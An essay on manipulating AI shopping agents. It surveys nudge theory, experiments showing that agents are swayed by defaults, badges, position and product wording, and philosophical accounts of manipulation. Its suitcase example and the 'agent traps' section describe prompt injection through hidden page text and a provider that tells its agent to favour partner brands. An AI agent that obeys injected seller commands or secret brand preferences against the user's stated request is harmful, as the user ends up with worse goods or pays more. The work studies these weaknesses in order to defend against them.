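# Whether manipulating an AI agent wrongs the person who delegated to it

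## Nudges, manipulation and choosing through an AI agent

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as browsing websites and buying things, for a person who has given it a task. Most AI agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from very large amounts of text. The person who gives the agent its task is its user, and the company that builds or runs the agent, and keeps control over how it behaves, is its provider. Once people shop through agents, anyone who wants to influence what they buy has a reason to influence the agent instead. A seller might cut a price, or might hide a sentence in a web page where only software will read it. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when influencing a person's choice amounts to manipulation, and when it wrongs that person. They have said much less about influencing something that chooses for a person,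 so most of the relevant ideas come from work on people who choose for themselves.

### Choice environments and nudges

Much of that work goes back to Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), an article about how employers, governments and businesses influence what people choose. Their simplest example is a cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever stands early in the line. She has to put the dishes in some order. She could pick the order that she thinks will leave customers best off, a random one, or one that makes them as obese as possible, or she could try to give them what they would have chosen on their own. The last option is difficult because, if the order of the dishes changes what people take, there may be no earlier preference for her to follow.

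Their other main example is the default, which is what a person gets if she does nothing. Several American employers switched from asking workers whether they wanted to join a 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan, to enrolling everyone who did not opt out. Enrolment rose dramatically, although workers had the same two options as before. Wording can have a similar effect. Patients agree to a risky operation far more often when told that 90 percent of patients are alive five years later than when told that 10 percent are dead. Doctors are affected too, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent the effect.

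A person's choice environment is everything she encounters when choosing, including the options, their order, the labels, the defaults and the surrounding text. Thaler and Sunstein call this "choice architecture". A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing what the options cost. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, moving fruit to the front of a cafeteria line is a nudge, but taxing desserts is not, because a tax changes what they cost.

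Koralus (2025) explains in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that defaults work in more than one way. Some workers stay in the pension plan because they never open the form, which takes time and attention to fill in. An employer could make everyone fill it in, but the wording might still matter, because people asked which option they reject answer differently, on average, from people asked which they accept. Koralus also warns against seeing such effects everywhere. Large framing effects are hard to find, and some shrink as people gain experience of trading. A 2022 reanalysis found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The word "predictably" in the definition is therefore an empirical claim about each nudge, and it has to be checked again when the chooser is software.

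Critics of nudging objected less to where people ended up than to how they got there. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch compare a driver who wears her seat belt only because the law compels her with a man who brushes his teeth under the influence of a subliminal message. The driver may resent the law, but she has considered the options it leaves her and chosen one, which the man has not. To the extent that nudges lessen people's control over their own evaluations, Hausman and Welch find them "alarmingly intrusive", where Thaler and Sunstein had thought them mild. They fear for people's autonomy, which means roughly running one's life by one's own judgement. Koralus worries that if enough choices come to a person already framed, the priorities that decide where she ends up will come less and less from her. These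 objections have more force against some nudges than others. A clearer label may improve a shopper's reasoning, while a trick of framing may work without her noticing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, philosophers have not agreed where along that range manipulation begins, but they broadly use the word for influence that bypasses or corrupts good decision-making, as opposed to honest persuasion or force.

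A cafeteria director can arrange the same dishes to make her customers healthier or to make them fatter. Online interfaces designed to get people to do what they would not have chosen on a fair presentation are called dark patterns. An airline that ticks the insurance box in advance, and counts on buyers not to notice, relies on the default just as the pension plan does. Other dark patterns fall outside the definition of a nudge. Some make an option harder to take, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. Others misstate the facts, such as a countdown clock that restarts whenever it reaches zero.

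### Delegating a purchase

To delegate is to give someone else a task and the authority to carry it out on one's behalf, as when a person hires a broker. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an AI assistant to get her a better mobile phone contract. The assistant retrieves a list from a price-comparison website, selects the best offer, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges for the cancellation fee to be paid from her bank account. The user decides only the aim, and the agent settles everything else, on pages she may never open. The agent therefore encounters the choice environment while the user pays for the result, whereas in a shop the same person usually does both.

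The 2026 holiday season was the first in which widely available assistants, such as Meta's Muse, could both find deals and complete the purchase, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of online merchants, describes agents such as Muse, ChatGPT and Grok finding products, filling the cart, entering shipping and payment details and checking out. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

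That growth started from almost nothing. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a *New York Times* figure of $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, recorded by Stripe, a payment company whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to bank accounts. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of every kind that Stripe processed during the same period a year earlier.

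Partial delegation is much more common. The commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace that most consumers use AI to discover products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves. The traffic data in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) are consistent with this. Visits to American retail sites from AI services rose 91 percent on Cyber Monday from the year before, and they ended in a purchase 72 percent more often than other visits did. Adobe counted people who clicked on a link, not agents that bought. Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (2026) reports research in Europe suggesting that people there seem comfortable with advice from AI, but that most are not ready to give an agent control of their money.

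There are at least two kinds of user. One hands over the whole purchase and never sees the alternatives. The other makes the final choice from a shortlist the agent drew up, so she can still refuse options, but only those on the list.

### Who can steer an agent

Steering is a neutral term for shaping an agent's choice environment or instructions to change what it picks. Sellers, the platforms that host them, and the agent's provider can all do it.

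Sellers control the price and description of their goods, and often much of the other text on the product page, which can include text that human visitors would never see. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, lists it among the threats that emerge as people grant their agents more permissions. Sellers also use open methods, and expect to change them. Katherine Black, a retail consultant, told Marketplace that advertisements aimed at bots will need to be less emotional and more transactional, and might come to resemble an auction in which advertisers bid for inclusion or bid their prices down. Her forecast rests on the belief that bots shop more rationally than people do. Koen Pauwels, a marketing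 professor, made that claim in the same Marketplace report, and experiments can test it.

Platforms, such as online marketplaces, decide how search results appear, which badges go beside which products and which positions are for sale. They have a financial stake in whether a person or an agent does the shopping, because retailers earn much bigger margins on advertising than on goods, and an agent may not respond to a banner as a person would. Platforms can also shut agents out. Amazon blocks outside agents, while other retailers set different limits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A block also affects what an agent chooses, because the agent has to pick from what it finds in other stores.

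The provider can influence an agent's choices without changing the product page. It can train the model to behave in certain ways, write standing instructions that the agent receives before the user's request, and decide which shops the agent consults. Gabriel and colleagues point out that dealings between a person and an AI system always involve a third party, the developer, whose goals may not match the user's. Muse is an example of how those goals could differ. It is free to use and expensive to run, and Meta hopes to offset the cost with transaction fees on the purchases its agents make, as Landymore reports. These fees give Meta an interest in Muse completing purchases, and perhaps in where it makes them, but they are not evidence that Meta steers what Muse picks.

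Manipulating an agent is different from an agent manipulating its own user. Gabriel and colleagues observe that even as people act through their assistants, the assistants act on them by influencing the information and opportunities they get. Koralus mostly fears this kind of influence, with AI systems nudging people. Here the agent influences the person, and theories about one person manipulating another apply fairly directly. When a seller steers an agent, the user may not acquire any new beliefs or desires. Both can happen in a single transaction. A provider might instruct its agent to prefer certain brands, and the agent might then use a slanted comparison to talk the user into one of them. But an agent can also give its user a candid report of a search that a seller has steered, so the two need separate treatment.

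### Wrongs and harms

Whether steering wrongs the user is a separate question from whether it harms her. A harm sets back someone's interests, while a wrong breaches a duty owed to a particular person. Ripstein (2007), in *As if it had never happened*, an essay on damages in private law, gives an example of each without the other. If I cut across your lawn without your consent, I wrong you, though any harm is trivial. If I lure customers away from your business, I harm you, perhaps badly, but I do you no legal wrong, because you had no right to their custom. Ripstein's examples concern legal rights, but everyday morality has similar cases, such as the friend who reads your diary and puts it back before you notice.

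Ripstein does not discuss AI agents, but his distinction between losing something and being wronged applies to their users. Somebody may wrong a user by steering her agent, even if the agent picks an excellent product and she loses nothing. She may also lose out without anyone wronging her, for example if her agent picks a poor product because the better one was out of stock. For Ripstein, whether she was wronged depends on what she had a right to. Here, that depends on what sellers, platforms and providers owe her, if anything, while her agent searches for her.

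### The suitcase example

Suppose that a user asks an agent for the lightest well-rated cabin suitcase under $200 and authorises it to buy. The agent finds two candidates on a marketplace, both with good ratings. Bag A costs $140 and weighs 1.9 kg. Bag B costs $175 and weighs 2.6 kg. Going by the request, the answer is A, which is 700 grams lighter. It is also $35 cheaper, although the user asked only for a price below $200. The seller of B would like the agent to pick B, and may do any of the following:

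1. cut the price of B;
2. publish accurate specifications for B in a form that software can easily read;
3. pay the platform for the top position in the search results;
4. show a "best seller" badge, which is true;
5. say that only two are left, which is false;
6. add text to the page that people cannot see, telling agents to choose B.

In case 7 the seller of B does nothing. The provider has told the agent to favour partner brands, and B comes from one of them.

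The price cut changes the terms on offer, so it is not a nudge under the definition above. The top position and the badge are closest to the cafeteria example because they change only how the goods are presented. The specifications add true information about the bag, while the stock warning adds a false claim. The invisible text is an attempt at prompt injection. Case 7 changes the agent's instructions and leaves the product page as it was.

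B weighs the same in all of these cases, so an agent that picks it has either departed from the request or read "lightest" as one consideration among several. The looser reading is not always a mistake, since a user who asked for the lightest bag might be glad to hear of a sturdy 2.6 kg one if its price fell to $60.

The cases also differ in what a careful shopper could have noticed on the page herself. She would see the price, the badge and the position, and she might have doubts about the two remaining bags. She would not see the invisible text or the provider's instruction. A user who has delegated the whole purchase doesn't look at the page. She gets an order confirmation, for bag B if the attempt worked or for bag A if it failed.

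## Experiments on how AI agents respond to nudges

In experiments, AI agents respond to nudges, in some cases far more than people do. They also do several things a rational shopper would do, such as preferring the cheaper of two similar products. The marketing professor Koen Pauwels believes that bots shop more rationally than people, which would suggest that a badge or a preselected option makes little difference to what they buy. Researchers have been testing this since 2025, mostly in simulated shops. They give an agent the same choice many times, change one thing about how the options appear, and count how often the pick changes. They assign the badge or the top position at random, so a difference in the counts comes from that change and not from the quality of the product.

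### Defaults and suggestions

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a game that psychologists had already run with people. The player picks one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each prize. She knows how many points each prize is worth, but the numbers in the baskets are hidden, and uncovering one loses her two points. She therefore has to weigh learning more about the baskets against losing points.

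In half of the rounds, the player could accept a default basket at the start or decline it and play as usual. People ended up with that basket in 51 percent of rounds without the offer and 88 percent of rounds with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted the default almost every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted it about as often as people did.

The default was a good choice, though, because it was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. Without the offer, GPT-4o Mini earned about 143 points a round, less than the 150 it would have earned by picking at random. With the offer, it earned 180, close to the best possible score of 184, while people earned 175. An agent that accepts every default does well as long as whoever sets the defaults chooses them well.

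Suggestions had worse results. In some rounds, a message at the start recommended a basket, picked at random, and showed one number from it for free. People followed this advice 37 percent of the time, and the models followed it between 62 and 99 percent of the time. GPT-4o had earned 171 points a round without suggestions, level with people, but no model earned more than 159 with them. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, most models still followed it more often than people did, but o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash followed it less often. Models sometimes switched from a better basket to a worse one.

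Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, rebuilt an online grocery shop from an earlier German experiment with people and had agents operate it through a web browser. The agents were told only that the user was planning a meal for friends and that they should pick their preferred product from the two in each of six categories, such as tomatoes and coffee. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 21,600 choices in total. Half of the agents ran without reasoning, and half ran with high reasoning effort, meaning that the model works through intermediate steps before it acts.

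The design ensured that an agent ignoring the nudges would pick the target product half the time. When the shop preselected that product, agents kept it 92 percent of the time on average without reasoning and 86 percent with reasoning. The rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the product 84 percent of the time without reasoning but 48 percent with reasoning, which is no better than chance and so no sign of a default effect. According to Halimeh and colleagues, the agents were more responsive to the nudges overall than the people in the original experiment.

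### Badges, endorsements and other text

Sellers can write about their own products, though they usually can't preselect them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that edits each web page before an agent reads it. The agent had two product pages open in a simulated store and had to put the better product in the cart. ABxLab added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one page or to neither. The team tested seventeen models with ten such lines and fifty pairs of products.

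The experiment had three versions. In the original, the two products could differ somewhat in price and customer rating. The second used pairs with equal ratings, and the third made the prices equal as well. For GPT-5, the extra line raised the chance of picking a product by 13 percentage points in the original version, 22 with equal ratings, and 53 with equal ratings and prices. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect started higher, at 37 points, and reached 56.

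The agents seem to have gone by the rating first. o4-mini favoured the better-rated product by 81 points, compared with 5 points for people. When ratings were equal, the agents went by price, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. A persuasive line could influence the choice most when neither rating nor price decided it.

Thirty people also made fifty choices each, but only with the original pairs. The extra line shifted their choices by 10 points, compared with 37 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 (13), GPT-5 Mini (9) and o3 (8) were close to the human figure. For these three models, the evidence that agents are more easily swayed than people comes more from ratings than from persuasive text. The human participants never saw the pairs with equal prices and ratings, so there is no human figure to compare with the largest effects on agents.

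The averages also mix different kinds of influence. The most effective line named the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, and the next most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". A free item, like a price cut, isn't a nudge, and neither is free shipping, which was also among the ten lines.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how a marketplace's product badges affect what agents choose. Their mock shop showed eight products and assigned the badges at random. For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10 percent of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 20 percent for GPT-4.1, 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. A warning that only a few items remained had little effect or a slightly negative one. The agents favored products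 the platform endorsed and were less likely to pick advertised ones, roughly as people do.

Product descriptions also affect what shopping agents choose, though less reliably. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one seller's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no detectable difference, but a few had a large effect. One phone cover gained 24 percentage points of market share. The average gain was between 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

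In the grocery shop, the label with the strongest effect marked one product in each category as having the highest customer satisfaction. Agents chose the labeled product 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with reasoning. This is harder to call a mistake than accepting a preselected box, because a careful shopper choosing between two unfamiliar brands of coffee, with no other information, might well take the one that customers liked better.

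### Order and position

Position is a cleaner test because the researchers shuffled the products at random, so position carried no information in these experiments. On a real marketplace, a high position may mean that other shoppers found the product relevant.

In the mock shop, all three models were more likely to pick products in the top row. GPT-4.1 was also more likely to pick from the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the right. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to pick a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Position still affected the agents' choices when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias moved from the bottom row to the top.

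In tests with ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it viewed first. Most of the other models tended to choose the one they viewed second, at least when ratings were equal. Differences in layout may explain part of the disagreement, since opening two tabs in turn isn't the same as seeing eight products at once. In any case, agents don't all prefer the same position, so a platform couldn't sell every seller a single best one.

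In the suitcase example, the seller of bag B might gain sales by paying for the top spot on the page but lose some because the spot is labeled "Sponsored". The mock shop results suggest that the gain would usually be larger than the loss.

### What a cue is worth in money

Counting how often an agent chooses the product with a cue can't distinguish between two cues that work every time, even if one would stop working as soon as the product cost a dollar more. Measuring a cue's effect in money gives a finer scale. Economists estimate a person's willingness to pay for a feature by finding how much extra she would pay before choosing the product without it, and a similar estimate is possible for an agent.

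Allouah and colleagues used a statistical model in which products with higher scores are more likely to be picked. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge added 1.060 to a product's score, and multiplying the price by *k* subtracted 1.623 × ln *k*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The two effects cancel out when ln *k* = 1.060 / 1.623 = 0.653, which gives *k* = 1.92. A seller who gains the badge could thus charge 92 percent more and be picked as often as before. The same calculation gives 65 percent for GPT-4.1 and 138 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are very large, and they depend on the fitted curve still holding when a price nearly doubles. The experiment kept its price changes small enough not to transform the choice.

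Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the trade-off more directly, by making a cue and a price compete in the same choice. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Take two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and describe both in neutral words.
2. Add one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers."
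3. Ask the agent which product it would recommend to a customer. Ask 24 times, switching which product has the sentence and which comes first.
4. Raise the price of the product with the sentence by 2 percent and ask again, then by 4 percent, and so on up to 26 percent.
5. Find the premium at which the agent picks that product only half of the time.

They call this premium the cue's price-equivalent. *S*(*g*) is the share of choices that go to the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction *g* more than the other, and the price-equivalent is the smallest *g* at which *S*(*g*) is one half or less. One half is the natural threshold because the product would get that share with no sentence and no premium.

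The price-equivalent describes how the agent trades a sentence against a price. Buecheler and colleagues say that it should not be read as willingness to pay, although the calculation looks similar. The agent has no budget and is not spending its own money, and the experiment names no particular user whose tastes the agent is supposed to serve. The price-equivalent therefore doesn't measure what the sentence is worth to the person paying.

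The following results are for six pairs of headphones. A dash means the agent already avoided the product with the sentence when the prices were equal.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o: picked at equal price | GPT-4o: price-equivalent | Claude Sonnet 4.6: picked at equal price | Claude Sonnet 4.6: price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 54% | 0.2% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% | 71% | 1.8% |
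| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% | 100% | 8.0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% | 75% | 1.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 19% | – |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% | 42% | – |

GPT-4o nearly always chose the headphones with the printed serial number, although every product of this kind might have one. It stopped choosing them once they cost about 2 percent more. When the headphones were instead described as recommended by experts, it kept choosing them until they cost almost 20 percent more. The experts' field also had to be relevant to the product. GPT-4o would accept a 1.9 percent higher price for a coffee machine recommended by audio experts, and a 21.6 percent higher price for one recommended by coffee experts.

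One comparison changed only the wording of a fact, as in studies where the wording of survival rates sways patients and doctors. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. GPT-4o would accept a price about 22 percent higher for the product with the positive wording, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference.

A high price-equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on an agent's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-selling headphones at more than twice the price of the others, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products about as often as the cheaper one. GPT-4o, by contrast, almost never picked a product that cost 10 percent more when neither product had a sentence attached, so its figures reflect the effect of the sentences.

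#### A worked example

If GPT-4o is choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same $129.99 price, specifications and rating, one seller can gain an advantage by adding the sentence about 10,000 customers. The sentence has a price-equivalent of 12.9 percent, so that seller can raise the price by $16.77, to $146.76, and still expect to be picked half of the time.

Suppose 100 users send agents to choose between the two pairs of headphones. The seller makes about 50 sales whether it leaves the sentence out and matches the other pair's price or includes the sentence and charges $16.77 more. The second option brings in about $838 more (50 × $16.77), all of it from the 50 users whose agents picked the seller's headphones. Each of them pays $16.77 more than the equivalent pair would have cost, an average of about $8.38 across all 100 users.

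If the seller instead left its price unchanged, GPT-4o would pick that seller's headphones every time, doubling the seller's sales to 100. Users would pay the same as before, and the rival seller would bear the whole loss. A smaller premium might be more profitable than either option, since a product can cost a little more and still be chosen most of the time.

These sums are rough. The 12.9 percent is pooled across six pairs of headphones, and the figure for the pair that cost $129.99 was 10.0 percent, or $13.00. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pooled figure is 1.8 percent, or $2.34. Also, the $16.77 is a loss to the user only if the sentence contains no information she would pay for. The researchers treated their sentences as true, and a user might reasonably pay something for a model that thousands of others have bought. But it is hard to see why she would pay more when told that 9 in 10 buyers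 keep a product than when told that 1 in 10 returns it.

The 12.9 percent is still far below the 65 to 138 percent that a badge was worth in the mock shop. The models differ, and a marketplace's endorsement may influence them more than a seller's boast. The set-ups also differ. A higher price is an obvious reason to reject one of two otherwise identical products, but it is only one of several considerations when choosing among the mock shop's eight, which differ in many ways. Real shopping is more like choosing among the eight, so the tidier method behind the smaller figure doesn't make that figure more realistic.

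### What makes agents harder to steer

The simplest remedies have had little effect. In the basket game, Cherep and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, and also showed them examples of how people had played. The examples made some models look for information more as people do, but the models remained just as easy to nudge in one way or another. In the mock shop, telling agents to ignore position left most of the position effect in place.

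More reasoning has helped against some nudges and not others. In the grocery shop, it made agents less likely to keep the preselected product and slightly more likely to choose the one with the highest customer satisfaction. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position effects were concentrated at lower reasoning effort. One possible explanation for both results is that a preselected box or a place on the page gives an agent no reason to buy a product, so it has less effect once the agent compares the products. A claim about satisfied customers looks like a reason, so an agent that thinks for longer may give it more weight.

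Telling the agent what the user wanted worked best. In the ABxLab experiments, Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, and the effect of expert endorsements nearly disappeared. When the models were told that the user valued such recommendations highly, they followed them almost every time. In the mock shop, recent models made almost no mistakes when the request named a budget, a colour or a brand, and asking them to prioritise price weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge.

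Going by these results, a true "best seller" badge on bag B would probably not outweigh its extra 700 grams if the user asked for the lightest suitcase, though nobody has tested that request. The badge would be much more likely to affect the choice if she asked for "a good suitcase". But the ABxLab models tended to follow stated preferences too rigidly, so a user who mentioned a tight budget got the cheaper product even when she might have paid a little more for a better one.

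It is hard to say whether newer models resist nudges better, because testing lags behind model releases. All eight models in the basket game are out of date, as are those in the ABxLab experiments and the mock shop. Most of the price-equivalents come from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. The grocery study used models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger ones since. The percentages apply to the versions tested and shouldn't be read as error rates for the agents people shop with today.

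Newer models show some signs of improvement. When one of several identical products was 1 percent cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o about 25 percent, and later models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would also pay far less than GPT-4o for most of the sentences in the table. But it chose the grocery product with the highest customer satisfaction every time, with or without reasoning. This may be because satisfaction is better evidence than sales, or because the agent had so little other information about the groceries.

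Jev, a September 2026 model that returns a choice directly instead of writing text, also responded unevenly to different nudges. It stopped choosing headphones recommended by experts when they cost 1.5 percent more, but accepted a premium of about 15 percent for headphones said to have 100,000 customers. These are too few models to establish a trend, but newer agents do seem to follow instructions and compare prices more reliably. That leaves nudges less influence, though a badge or a sentence can still decide the choice between closely matched products.

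### Web content built to mislead agents

The nudges described so far are ordinary shop design, or close to it, but some web content exists only to mislead software. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts such content into six types by what it targets. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* summarises the targets as what the agent perceives, how it reasons, what it remembers, what it does, how groups of agents behave together, and the person who supervises the agent. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* lists promoting products among the purposes of such content, along with stealing data and spreading information at scale.

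The invisible text on bag B's page is a trap that acts on perception, because it exploits the difference between what software reads and what a person sees. The nudges above are closer to traps that act on reasoning, which include content that distorts the agent's conclusions by sounding authoritative or emotional. A line about leading experts could be honest advertising or part of such a trap, depending on whether it is true and what its purpose is.

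Matija Franklin, the paper's lead author, says that researchers have demonstrated attacks of every type. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but they don't show how often they work on the agents people use, and many of the types have no standard test. According to the paper, the law also leaves unclear whether the operator, the company behind the model or the owner of the website should be held responsible if a compromised agent commits a financial crime.

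### Changed choices and the user's interests

Steering can change what a user ends up with, sometimes in ways that hardly any user would endorse. An agent that swaps a better basket for a worse one has failed by the game's only standard. An agent that pays 22 percent more because a return rate is worded as a keep rate has spent the user's money on a difference in wording. An agent that picks a lamp because it is in the second column, when a better one is in the fourth, leaves the user with a worse lamp and no benefit in return.

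Other changes are harder to judge because most of the shopping experiments had no real user. The agents got a general request and had to guess what a typical person would like. If an agent then chose the coffee with the most satisfied customers, there was no user who might have wanted the other one. The default basket even left the models better off. A strong response to a nudge is therefore not necessarily a bad choice. To say how often it is, researchers would need to know what users wanted.

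We also can't tell from a choice rate whether anyone has been wronged. When the headphone seller keeps its price at $129.99, a single sentence doubles its sales and users lose no money, but a user might still object if the sentence were false or had been hidden from her. When the seller charges $146.76, some users lose money, but the sentence is true, the price is on the page, and shops have long used the same methods on people. Whether the users' agents were manipulated or only weighed weak evidence badly depends on what counts as manipulation.

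## Whether an AI agent can be manipulated

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and most define it with a human target in mind. Their definitions mention conscious awareness, beliefs, emotions or reasons, and an AI agent may lack some or all of these. Research on AI has mostly examined whether a machine can manipulate a person. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) is slightly broader, because it refers to changing the mental states of "other intelligent systems (such as humans)", but it isn't about shopping agents. Applying these accounts to a steered agent therefore extends them, and the verdicts on the suitcase are not the philosophers' own.

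In the suitcase example, the user asked for the lightest well-rated cabin bag, and bag B is 700 grams heavier than bag A. The seller of B may show a true "best seller" badge (case 4), falsely claim that only two are left (case 5), or add text, invisible to people, that tells agents to choose B (case 6). Suppose each tactic works and the agent buys B.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. They write that influencing people covertly means influencing them in a way they "aren't consciously aware of" and "couldn't easily become aware of" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

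Case 6 is hidden influence on the agent because the seller has disguised who wrote the text. The invisible lettering hides the text only from the user, since the agent reads it as easily as it reads the price. But the agent may not recognize that the seller wrote it, and a prompt injection would usually fail if the agent recognized that it came from a seller and not from its user or provider. If the seller had printed the same command in large type, everyone could have seen it and the agent might still have obeyed it.

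The agent in case 5 can see the stock warning but can't see that it is false, and has no easy way to count the seller's bags. With the true badge, nothing on the page is concealed. An influence can still be hidden if the target notices the cue but not its effect, as when patients hear a survival rate without realising that the wording has swayed them. An agent might likewise buy B and cite its sturdy wheels as the reason, without mentioning the badge.

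The word "consciously" makes the definition too broad if AI agents have no conscious awareness. They wouldn't be consciously aware of any influence, so even an honest price cut would count as manipulation. To apply sensibly to agents, the definition needs a functional substitute, such as whether the agent can report the influence and take account of it.

Human cases also give reason to doubt that manipulation must be hidden. People usually notice when someone nags them or tries to make them feel guilty, and these are standard examples of manipulation. Klenk argues on such grounds in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. A page that openly repeated "buy bag B" until the agent gave in would be a similar case.

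### Influence that fails to engage reflection

Cass Sunstein takes manipulation to be influence that does not adequately engage the target's rational capacities (as summarised by Jongepier and Klenk in *Online manipulation*, 2022). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for the legal right against manipulation that he proposes.

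Case 6 fits this account best. The command to choose B gives the agent no reason to prefer B, and it works only if the agent obeys instead of comparing the bags. The badge is weak evidence that other buyers liked B, which a reasoning agent can consider alongside the 700 grams. The badge is therefore unlikely to count as manipulation, unless the agent responds to it without considering what it means.

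The false stock warning is harder to classify. Someone can reason well from a false premise, so a lie doesn't always literally bypass reason. A claim of scarcity also hurries people, which cuts their reflection short. Nothing suggests that it hurries agents, and such warnings did little to sell products in the mock shop. A defender of the account could say that the lie subverts the agent's reasoning by giving it false information, but that defense relies mostly on the idea of trickery.

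Agents also differ in how much they deliberate, and some choose without deliberating at all. It is hard to see how a seller could bypass reflection in an agent that does not reflect.

### Trickery

Robert Noggle (1996) holds that norms govern our beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief violates these norms if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. On his account, a person acts manipulatively when they try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate these norms. The norms are judged by the influencer's own standards, so a person who sincerely passes on a mistake isn't manipulating anyone.

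Case 5 is a clear example, provided that agents have something like beliefs. The seller knows that more than two bags are left and tries to make the agent believe there are only two. In case 6, the seller tries to make the agent believe that a command comes from somebody entitled to give it. In case 4, the seller is offering evidence if they think popularity is a fair guide to quality, but is attempting a minor misdirection if they hope the badge will draw attention away from the extra 700 grams.

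Since an attempt is enough, the seller acts manipulatively even if the agent buys A. "Belief" here can mean whatever state makes the agent act as though two bags were left. On a stricter reading, whether a seller is manipulating the agent would depend on the seller's philosophy of mind, which would be strange. Suppose two sellers post the same false stock warning. One thinks of shopping agents as gullible customers and wants them to believe it. The other thinks of them as software without beliefs, and so can't be trying to give them any. Only the first would then count as manipulating the agent.

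Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025) is easier to extend to AI agents. On this account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty mental state or a weak-willed choice. If an agent buys a heavier bag for someone who asked for the lightest, it has made a mistake by the standard of the request, whatever goes on inside it. This reading goes further than Noggle's, because the mistakes he describes are in someone's thinking or willing.

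### Indifference to reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that defining manipulation as trickery leaves out too many cases. One of his examples, adapted from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but learns that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. She seems to have manipulated them, even though they reasoned well and reached a sensible view.

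Klenk suggests that manipulators share a kind of negligence: they choose a method because it works, not because it shows the target reasons. Roughly, an influencer avoids manipulating only if the method reveals reasons to the target and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it had not. A method reveals reasons if it helps the target do what the reasons support because the target recognises them. Arguments can do this, as can pictures and displays of emotion.

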